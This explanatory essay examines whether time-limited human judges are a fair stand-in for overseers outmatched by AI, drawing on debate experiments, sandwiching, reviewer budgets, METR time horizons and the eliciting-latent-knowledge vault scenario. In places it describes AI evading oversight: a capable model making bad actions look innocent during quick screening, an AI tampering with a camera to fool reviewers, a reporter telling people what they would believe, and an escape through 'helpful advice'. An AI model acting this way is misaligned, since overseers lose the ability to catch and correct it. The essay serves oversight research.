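# Time Limits and Capability Gaps: Can a Rushed Human Stand In for One Outmatched by an AI?

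## What does a time limit on human judges stand in for?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems by methods that keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors. The overseer is the person or system that judges whether an AI's output or action is good, and much of today's training depends on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards highly rated answers. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they can't, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the same process trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

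Testing an oversight method for that situation is difficult because scoring an overseer's verdicts requires the right answers, and nobody has them for a question that no human can settle. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described the aim as improving on tasks "where we don't even know what it means to do a better job". Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers somebody knows, and they handicap the judge (whoever plays the overseer's role in the experiment). This handicap stands in for the disadvantage of a human overseeing a stronger AI.

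A time limit is one of the easiest ways to simulate a capability gap between a human judge and an AI. The experimenter finds people who could answer the question and stops them before they finish. Whether the results also hold for an overseer who is actually outmatched by an AI depends on how similar the two situations are.

### Sandwiching

The usual design for these experiments is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to supervise the model well enough that its judgments match those of the more capable group. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was trained on a lot of medical writing but did not reliably give the best advice in it.

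*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a set of rules. The non-experts may use any tool, including the untrustworthy model, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts only grade the result at the end. Where a test already has reliable answers, those can replace the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, measuring an oversight method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with the same model.

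Sandwiching makes the problem measurable by studying a model that outmatches some particular humans rather than humans in general. In an appendix to the proposal, Cotra acknowledged that a model might be better than every human at some task, leaving no more capable group to do the grading. Cotra's working assumption for that case was that techniques that had succeeded in sandwiching would have a good chance of continuing to succeed. Five years later, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that no current experiment reproduces the target situation and that all of them, including their own, rely on imperfect proxies.

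The design doesn't specify where the less capable people come from. An experimenter can recruit people who lack the relevant expertise. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested the easier option of taking people who could solve the task and giving them too little time, or withholding some of the relevant facts. Any careful reader can then serve as a judge, or supply the right answer if given no time limit.

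### Ninety seconds with a short story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used a time limit to study debate, in which two AIs or people argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not find the answer alone might still pick the right side.

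The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three short supporting quotations. Half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. The researchers paid writers a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

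Then 194 crowdworkers acted as judges. Each could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. While it ran, they could search the whole story. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. When the 90 seconds ended, the material disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to settle on an answer.

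Adding the arguments did not improve judges' accuracy, which was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and quotations. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong option passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, accuracy was 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotations, and 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

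Parrish and colleagues admitted that the time limit made the task more artificial than they wanted. In pilot rounds with a separate pool of judges, they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. In the main experiment, which used the 90-second limit, the median judgment took 69 seconds with the story alone and under a minute with help. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

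The pilot comparison shows that the choice between one minute and two hardly matters, but it doesn't show that these judges had enough time. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a story of this length ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and people who have read it answer such questions well. A second minute allows only a little more skimming.

The same group then tested debate under more favorable conditions. The writers in the first experiment had worked independently, whereas real debaters answer each other. So for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the more accurate half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. They based the time limit on pilot timings, so that judges could read the arguments and consult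 the story even on longer or harder questions.

Again, the differences were not statistically significant. Judges answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8 percent with arguments, and 72.2 percent with counter-arguments as well. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75 percent sure, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

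The first page of the single-turn paper names two cases in which people cannot readily check an answer: dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, and long text in which anyone could find the answer given enough time. The researchers chose long text as their case study, so the two null results give no evidence, in either direction, about whether arguments help a judge who lacks expertise. The follow-up ends by acknowledging that debate may still help on highly technical tasks. The questions are hard for someone who has not read the story, but QuALITY's makers meant them for any college-educated reader of English who has, so "hard" in both titles has a narrower meaning than it may suggest.

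### Five kinds of gap

A judge can be at a disadvantage in several largely unrelated ways, which one example can illustrate. Suppose an AI system recommends switching a hospital patient from one blood thinner to another, and an overseer must approve or reject the change.

In a *time gap*, the overseer is like a blood specialist who has five minutes with a patient's complete record, which runs to several hundred pages. Given an afternoon, the specialist would reach the right verdict unaided. A judge who has 90 seconds with a 5,000-word story is in the same position.

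In an *access gap*, the same specialist has the whole afternoon, but the hospital's software displays only the AI's summary of the record, so extra time can't recover a laboratory result the summary leaves out. Michael and colleagues created this kind of gap by hiding the QuALITY story from the judge, who saw only the parts the debaters chose to quote. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. They argued that hiding the text is closer than a time limit to the situation of judging far more knowledgeable systems, because a judge who can skim the story may ignore the arguments. They acknowledged that a hidden text captures only a limited notion of expertise, and that their results might not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning.

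A *knowledge gap* arises when the AI has a relevant fact that the overseer lacks. For example, the overseer may be a good surgeon with the full record and plenty of time who never learned that the new drug interacts badly with the patient's epilepsy medicine. Carro and colleagues worked with this kind of gap when they asked members of the public to judge claims about subjects such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules without consulting outside sources.

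A *skill gap* remains if the surgeon has every relevant fact but reasons about those facts less well than the AI does, for example by misjudging how the patient's failing kidneys shift the balance between the risk of a clot and the risk of a bleed. Experiments with AI judges can separate a skill gap from an access gap quite cleanly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) distinguishes debates in which the judge is a weaker model than the debaters from debates in which all the models are equal but the judge cannot see the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extends the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where a weaker judge can see the whole problem and still fail to solve it.

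The last kind is a *concept gap*, in which the overseer lacks the ideas needed to state the reason for the AI's recommendation, let alone check it. Here the recommendation rests on a way of grouping patients that matches no textbook diagnosis. A physician in 1820 would have been in the same position if told to treat a stomach ulcer with an antibiotic. The physician could have studied that advice for a year and still lacked the idea of a bacterial infection. Reading-comprehension experiments do not test this gap, because a short story uses ideas its readers already have or explains new ones as it goes.

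An overseer of a very capable system would probably face several of these at once. Carro and colleagues, drawing on Kenton's work, expect the long-run gap between people and AI to span reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they would like experiments to reflect that.

### Accuracy as a function of time

A little notation makes the comparison between rushed and outmatched judges more exact. Let *a(t)* be the probability that an unaided overseer reaches the right verdict after working on a case for time *t*. "Unaided" means that the overseer has the case material and no adviser, and does not go away to take a course. Let *e* be the accuracy of the expert whose verdicts serve as the reference, and let *T* be the longest time anyone can afford to spend on one verdict. Then *a(t)* can behave in three ways:

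- It reaches *e* at some time no longer than *T*.
- It reaches *e*, but only at some time longer than *T*.
- It levels off below *e* and never gets there.

These numbers are invented only to show the shapes of the curves. Suppose the expert is right 95 percent of the time and the hospital can pay for two hours per verdict. On all three curves, the overseer is right 60 percent of the time after five minutes. On the affordable curve, accuracy rises to 80 percent after half an hour and 95 percent after ninety minutes. On the unaffordable curve, it reaches 68 percent after two hours and 95 percent only after six months of reviewing old cases by hand. On the plateau, it also reaches 68 percent after two hours, then 70 percent after a day, and it stays at 70 percent whether the overseer takes six months or thirty years.

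After five minutes, all three overseers perform the same. After two hours, two of them still perform the same as each other, although one would improve if the budget covered more hours and the other has reached a plateau. Here, a "difference in kind" means a plateau like this, a gap that more time on the task would not close without new learning or help.

Short measurements can also mislead in the other direction, by making accuracy seem to have stopped rising. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, judges' accuracy was nearly flat between 60 and 120 seconds, but it must rise again later, once a reader has had time to finish the story.

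The type of gap doesn't determine the shape of the curve as neatly as the definitions suggest. An access gap produces a plateau almost by construction. A skill gap might produce either shape, since a weak reasoner who checks every step twice may reach the right answer late or never. An overseer can also learn a good deal in six months, so we have to decide how much learning makes them a different overseer, and that decision can determine whether a given curve levels off.

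An experiment with a time limit takes a judge who would reach the expert's level within about half an hour, stops them after 90 seconds, and tests whether some form of help raises their accuracy at that point. This directly imitates both the affordable and the unaffordable curve, because the judge lacks time in both cases, but the shortage in the unaffordable case is much larger. A judge with 90 seconds for a half-hour task has a twentieth of the time needed, while the hypothetical overseer with two hours for six months' work has about one five-hundredth. Help that makes up for a twentyfold shortage may not be enough for that overseer.

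Using a rushed judge to imitate one on the plateau assumes that whatever helps a judge who is still improving will also help one who has stopped. There is some reason to doubt this, because a time limit mostly takes away the chance to search, and a rushed reader can often recognize the right passage once somebody points to it. That fits the finding that quotations helped the 90-second judges while arguments did not. An overseer on the plateau may have read that passage many times already and missed what it implies. A good debate might still break the problem into steps small enough for that overseer to check, which would raise the limit on what the overseer can judge correctly as well as save time. This is a large part of what advocates of debate hope for, but an experiment with rushed readers of short stories cannot test it, because those readers could have reached the answer by reading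 on.

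## Why might overseers mainly lack time?

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) describes a situation in which AIs take so many actions that people can't investigate each one for long enough to understand it, though they would eventually understand any one of them. Shlegeris thought this situation more central than the one usually discussed in scalable oversight, where one extremely powerful AI takes an action whose subtle properties no human can understand. These overseers are on the curve from the previous section that requires too much investigation, not on the plateau.

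Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reasoned roughly as follows. A developer has to oversee many actions, whether to train a model on the verdicts or to catch something dangerous, so it has to decide how much human labor to spend on each. That amount will be a tiny fraction of the project's total cost, and it determines how subtle a bad action can be before reviewers miss it. An oversight method is then worth having if it gives better verdicts for the same human time, or equally good verdicts for less, even if people could have found everything it reveals without help.

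So far, this would hold for almost any large organization that checks its own work. The contentious step is the claim about how hard the actions will be to assess. Shlegeris expects much of the danger from AI to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. Shlegeris found it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the developer spent its entire budget investigating it, but very plausible that reviewers with a realistic budget would miss it. Shlegeris conceded that for arbitrarily subtle actions, the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" stops mattering. The argument depends mostly on this judgment of plausibility about a particular generation of models, and it gives no reason to accept that judgment to someone who expects the dangerous models to be far beyond human ability.

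A commenter's example under the post helps clarify what "understand" means here. An AI fixes a bug, tests the new code and submits it for approval. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole, but need not know what the best fix would have been. This makes the claim easier to believe for rating the change, since a working fix is often easier to recognize than to write, but ruling out a well-hidden security hole can take longer than writing the code did.

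### Twelve minutes per action

Suppose a developer has 2,000 hours of reviewers' time, about one person's working year, and its AI agents take 10,000 actions that matter. If *B* is the total reviewing time and *N* the number of actions, each action gets

*T = B / N* = 2,000 hours / 10,000 = 12 minutes.

Now suppose that a reviewer needs ten hours to assess one of these actions properly. The developer has enough reviewer time to do this for 200 actions. Doing it for all 10,000 would take 100,000 hours, or fifty times the budget. So although the reviewers could properly assess any single action, 98 percent of the actions will never get a proper review.

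The developer could divide the time unequally. If a quick screening picked out the most suspicious 1 percent of actions, spending ten hours on each of those 100 would use half the budget and leave about six minutes for each of the rest. That works as long as bad actions look suspicious within six minutes, which a capable model avoiding detection would try to prevent. Random checks don't have this weakness, but 200 of them would miss any particular bad action 98 times in 100.

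In this example, the goal of oversight research is to cut review time fiftyfold. A debate or an AI-written critique that let a reviewer reach the ten-hour verdict in twelve minutes would completely solve the developer's problem, even if the reviewer learned nothing they wouldn't have learned by working alone for ten hours. If future oversight is like this, a time limit seems a reasonable stand-in for the overseer's disadvantage.

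Shlegeris distinguished two problems with slow reviewing. Oversight may have too little throughput, so that reviewers can't produce enough verdicts on the budget, or too much latency, so that the verdicts arrive too late. In the example, hiring fifty times as many reviewers would fix throughput but not latency, because each verdict would still come ten hours after the action. Agents that needed permission to do something risky would sit idle while they waited. Training can also suffer if the model learns continuously from its own recent behavior, because the model will have changed by the time a verdict arrives.

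### How many labels does training need?

When reviewers' verdicts, called labels, serve as training data, the developer has some choice over *N*. Much depends on sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each label. If a future model could learn as much from 200 labels as today's does from 10,000, the developer in the example could spend ten hours on each label without hiring anyone. Shlegeris thought people often overlooked this possibility, and asked for careful research on how the trade-off between label quantity and quality changes as models grow. One commenter pointed to a paper in which larger reinforcement learning models learned more from each sample, although the experiments involved several agents learning together.

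In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained language models to classify text, using a fixed budget that could buy many unreliable labels or fewer reliable ones. Depending on the budget and the task, sometimes the quantity of labels mattered most and sometimes their quality did. In between, combining cheap and expensive labels gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. At a fixed labeling budget, adding a few worked examples to the model's prompt also raised accuracy by up to five percentage points, by drawing on what the model already knew about the task.

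These results suggest that a developer could sometimes do better with fewer, more expensive labels, but they come from ordinary classification tasks with known answers. Rushed oversight of a capable model may produce a worse kind of error. If reviewers who spend twelve minutes on each action are wrong 30 percent of the time at random, training can average out much of the noise. If they are all wrong about the same 30 percent of actions because those are the subtle ones, no number of twelve-minute labels can replace a smaller number of ten-hour ones, since more labels of the same kind only train the model more strongly to treat such actions as acceptable.

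Shlegeris concluded that researchers will probably be able to produce a few correct labels themselves, but slowly and at some expense, much as they can find new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) but take a long time over each. They would lose the quick feedback of changing a model and immediately checking a fresh batch of its actions. Shlegeris also suggested measuring how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for example when they audit code for deliberately planted backdoors. This would plot the previous section's curve *a(t)* for work that matters. Giving people two minutes with a short story covers very little of that curve.

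Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, replied in the comments with a "+1 to the quantitative story" and two links. The first was to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, which Irving described as covering the purest quantitative situation for debate. In its model, a long computation that consults human judgment many times defines the right answer. People could in principle make all those judgments, but debate lets them settle the answer by making only a few. Irving qualified the agreement with the second link, which concerned obfuscated arguments, long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate. Irving introduced it as a step towards adding the non-quantitative aspects back in.

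### Volume already strains review

Software development now offers a real case of the situation Shlegeris described. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They draw partly on testimony from inside the companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it.

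For harder evidence, Bodkin and colleagues used the public records of open-source AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes that someone else normally reviews before it enters the shared code. They compared the first three months of 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of the later period, 17 percent of pull requests showed signs of AI authorship, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code than in early 2024.

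Over the same period, human reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of that level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the others. The share of pull requests that received any human review was much steadier, at around 80 percent where the researchers detected no AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of core contributors. Review was rarest for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. The share of their pull requests that received review fell from roughly half in early 2024 to below 30 percent, although the decline was smaller among repositories that were active throughout.

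If the typical contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write 0.36 to 0.46 times as many comments per line, the number of comments per contributor has hardly changed. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different sets of people. Still, it is about what one would expect if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over nearly three times as much code.

Other explanations could account for part of the decline. Bodkin and colleagues counted generated files and copied-in libraries as lines of code, though reviewers have little reason to comment on those at length. They left out the text of review summaries and comments by review bots, which may now catch small mistakes that people used to point out. Their detection methods give only a lower bound on AI use, so many of the "non-AI" pull requests probably contain AI-written code. Frontier labs' private code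 may also differ from open-source code in either direction.

The larger difficulty is that comment counts don't measure understanding, as the researchers say. A reviewer who skims 1,000 lines for lack of time and one who reads every line without following the design may both leave a single comment. The data show that people are spreading their attention thinner, but not that they would have reached the right verdict with more time, which is the other half of Shlegeris's claim.

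A shortage of time may also lead to a shortage of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An overseer who copes with the volume of work by delegating for a few years could develop a similar skill gap, and having enough time again wouldn't close it immediately.

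### Auditing a few contributions thoroughly

As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which concentrate effort on a small sample of work. Independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering work, study it, and then question the people responsible at short notice for perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defense. The contributors may use software to display their work but may not have an AI answer for them, and they must together be able to explain the design, the code and the process. If they can't, the company must halt any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. Repeated failures bring heavier penalties.

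The case for sampling is statistical. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 99 percent chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or some 45 hours per audit, not counting the time needed to get to know the company.

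At that rate, the 2,000 hours in the earlier example would cover 44 audits. That is enough to detect a 10 percent failure rate with 99 percent probability, but almost useless for finding one backdoor among 10,000 actions. A company can learn from these audits that its staff no longer understand what they approve, but the audits can't replace the ten hours missing from the review of each action.

Nobody has yet run such an audit at a frontier lab, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. Their standards also don't require contributors to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry understands about deep learning. This exemption is sensible, since otherwise everyone would fail, but it means that the audits test human understanding only where Bodkin and colleagues expect people to be capable of it. They leave out the part of AI research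 where extra hours may help least.

### Measuring AI capability in human time

If overseers mainly lack time, an AI's advantage over them can be expressed in hours. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a way to do this in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a *t*-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI at tasks such as sitting exams or diagnosing patients. On this scale, an expert who has an hour to oversee a one-month AGI is a rushed judge.

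METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something similar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve for each model in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

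*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (d / h)<sup>β</sup>)*,

where *d* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the horizon. When *d* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. This update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology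 Review's reporting. METR had warned in May that its previous tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism, finding that at 80 percent reliability, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios suggest that a model with a 20-hour horizon on tidy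 tasks that a computer can grade would have a much shorter one on messy work, but they don't show an error in METR's measurements, because the estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores.

Measuring tasks in human time poses a more basic problem for the question of oversight. METR times a task by averaging the times of the people who finished it, so a task measured this way is one that some human can do. ErnestScribbler notes that the data include a few tasks at which no human succeeded, and for these METR estimates the time. A task that nobody could finish in any amount of time has no length on this scale. A rise in the horizon from one hour to 20 therefore can't count as evidence that the gap between people and AI consists of time, because METR built that assumption into the measurement when it chose the tasks.

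Task lengths also depend on who does the tasks. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, so a 20-hour task is one that takes 20 hours for somebody who already has the skills. An overseer without them might not finish in 20 weeks. These times also cover doing the task, while an overseer has to judge the result. Judging takes almost no human time for METR's automatically graded tasks, but it could take longer than doing the work if the result contains a subtle security hole.

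Ngo's definition avoids part of this, since it compares the AI with experts and doesn't require them to finish. If the experts level off below the AI on some task, the AI beats them there for every value of *t*. But the definition concerns *most* tasks, so a minority of such plateaus wouldn't show up in the final number, and those might be the cases an overseer should worry about. Ngo also held that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be split into shorter pieces. Optimists and pessimists about debate disagree largely about whether hard judgments can be split like that, so that people can check the pieces and trust the whole.

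METR's less tidy tasks bear more directly on the dispute, because people had to judge the models' work themselves. In one, Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". This fits Shlegeris's view that researchers can still produce a few careful verdicts of their own. The results would no longer fit if METR's staff rejected a model's evaluation after studying it for as long as they liked, and it later proved better than theirs.

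## Why might overseers lack something time cannot supply?

A reviewer who can study an AI's plan for as long as they like and still misjudges it needs something other than time. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described such a limit in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would take more than speed. He found the strong kind hard to describe and gave the example of a dog whose mind had been enormously sped up, asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight.

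Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no. On the curve *a(t)*, a faster dog reaches its plateau sooner, but the plateau is no higher. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Nobody can rewire a human overseer, but overseers can study, and it isn't obvious whether study is more like speeding up the dog or rewiring it.

Speed alone can be dangerous. Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. But he also observed that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, which thinks faster than a human but no better. Limiting judges' time rests on the same assumption, since giving a judge 90 seconds for half an hour's reading is much like keeping the judge's speed the same and making the debaters twenty times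 faster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes his definitions, a speed superintelligence does what a human could do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and it need not be faster at anything else. Bostrom estimated that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Human examiners could still judge that thesis soundly by reading it at their usual pace, although they would fall behind if a new one arrived every afternoon. If a quality superintelligence wrote the thesis, they might read every page and still be unable to tell whether it was right.

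Bostrom had two reasons for thinking that intelligence involves more than speed. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, yet they are far worse at long-term planning and abstract reasoning. And some people, such as those born unable to recognize a simple tune, lack one narrow ability though their minds otherwise work normally. Bostrom inferred that other minds might have talents that no human has. These comparisons make it plausible that ability depends on how a mind works as well as how fast it runs. But they all concern minds at or below the human level, and Bostrom admitted that we have no experience of anything above it.

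Bostrom also described the problems where quality would matter most. They have many interdependent parts, their steps can't be verified independently, and they may require ideas too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. Debate relies on splitting a hard judgment into pieces that a person can check, so it would probably fail on such problems however long the judge had.

### An air conditioner in the tenth century

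In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked what a weaker mind could recognize, whereas Vinge and Bostrom were mostly concerned with what a stronger mind could produce. He called an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but only within the game. Uncontainability is *strong* when the agent also knows facts that let it win by strategies we wouldn't recognize as successful even if we saw them in advance.

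The companion page *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how a person in the twentieth might cool a house. They would understand the problem and might cleverly suggest diverting a stream through the living room. But even if they had the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. More time to search for an answer would be useless, because the blueprint already gives them one.

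But an explanation would close this particular gap. People in the tenth century had much the same brains as we do, so a patient teacher could presumably have taught one of them the physics. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether an AI could have plans that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Some philosophers argue that human understanding has no such limit.

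History gives one reason to expect strong uncontainability from advanced AI. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, and we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of nature. Some domains, such as human psychology, are also complicated, poorly understood and full of past surprises. Strong uncontainability is least likely where people know the rules well. Even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry, and no opponent can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. An overseer could therefore need only more time to understand an AI in one domain, but lack the concepts to understand the same AI in another.

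### One weakness in a hundred

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes both situations in a single scenario. An AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some sequences would produce good footage by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. An AI that correctly predicts the faked footage must somehow represent the tampering, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses the AI's knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

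Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious approach, which is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label correctly. A *direct translator* would report what the model has inferred about the vault, and a *human simulator* would report what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. Their answers differ only when the AI does something that people would misread.

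To separate the two, suppose a person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The observer would understand the trick if the operator explained it. Now suppose instead that a superhuman AI corrupts the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors unknown to people, under conditions that look innocent to them.

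An observer who checks *k* of the 100 weaknesses in random order has a *k*/100 chance of finding the one the operator used, which is 3 percent after three checks and 100 percent after the whole list. At ten minutes per check, the list takes about 17 hours. The chance of finding the transistor attack stays at zero no matter how much time the observer spends on the list, because the attack isn't on it.

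Christiano and colleagues then considered letting people learn. AI assistants might teach them the missing physics, but training such assistants could take much more computation than training the AI that runs the vault. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. In this version, people could close the concept gap with enough computation, which brings the problem closer to Shlegeris's view that overseers are mainly limited by resources.

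The hardest case Christiano and colleagues consider is an *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI's categories don't match ours. The most accurate model of the vault might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted that model could predict the footage and still not know how to use the model to find out whether the diamond was safe. They had some hope even here, because they thought the right correspondence might "click into place" once somebody found it, perhaps after a few years' work on a model that science alone would have taken tens of thousands of years to reach.

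They deliberately looked for worst cases and rejected any training strategy that could fail in a scenario they could coherently describe, however unlikely. Their scenario is therefore good evidence about what a concept gap would do to oversight, but not about how often overseers will face one.

### From rushed judges to outmatched ones

These arguments add up to a case against treating rushed judges as a stand-in for outmatched ones:

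1. A rushed judge has the concepts needed to recognize the right answer and lacks only the time to find and weigh the evidence.
2. Help can therefore make a rushed judge more accurate just by finding the evidence faster, without supplying any new concept.
3. A judge outmatched by an AI may lack some of the concepts needed to recognize the right answer, and finding the evidence faster would not supply them.
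4. So a method's success with rushed judges does not establish that it will succeed with outmatched ones.

The conclusion is modest, since a method could work for both rushed and outmatched judges, for instance if its explanations taught the outmatched judge what was missing. Most of the disagreement is about the word "may" in the third premise. Someone who agrees with Shlegeris that the first dangerous models won't be much smarter than people can accept all four steps and reply that missing concepts will rarely matter. To settle that, researchers need a way to tell whether a judge is rushed or outmatched.

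### Five predictions

Suppose two inspectors examine the vault after an attack. The rushed inspector knows all 100 weaknesses but has only half an hour, enough for three checks. The outmatched inspector has unlimited time but faces the transistor attack without knowing the physics behind it. If the argument above is right, the two inspectors should differ in five ways.

Extra time should help the rushed inspector but not the outmatched one. The extension has to be long, because a second half hour raises the rushed inspector's chance of success only from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that would probably go undetected in a small experiment. The experimenter also has to keep the outmatched inspector from using the extra weeks to study physics.

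The rushed inspector should only need to be shown where the evidence is, and will find the tampering in ten minutes if somebody suggests looking at weakness 9. The outmatched inspector can look straight at the voltages that corrupted the memory and see nothing unusual, so also needs an explanation of why those voltages matter.

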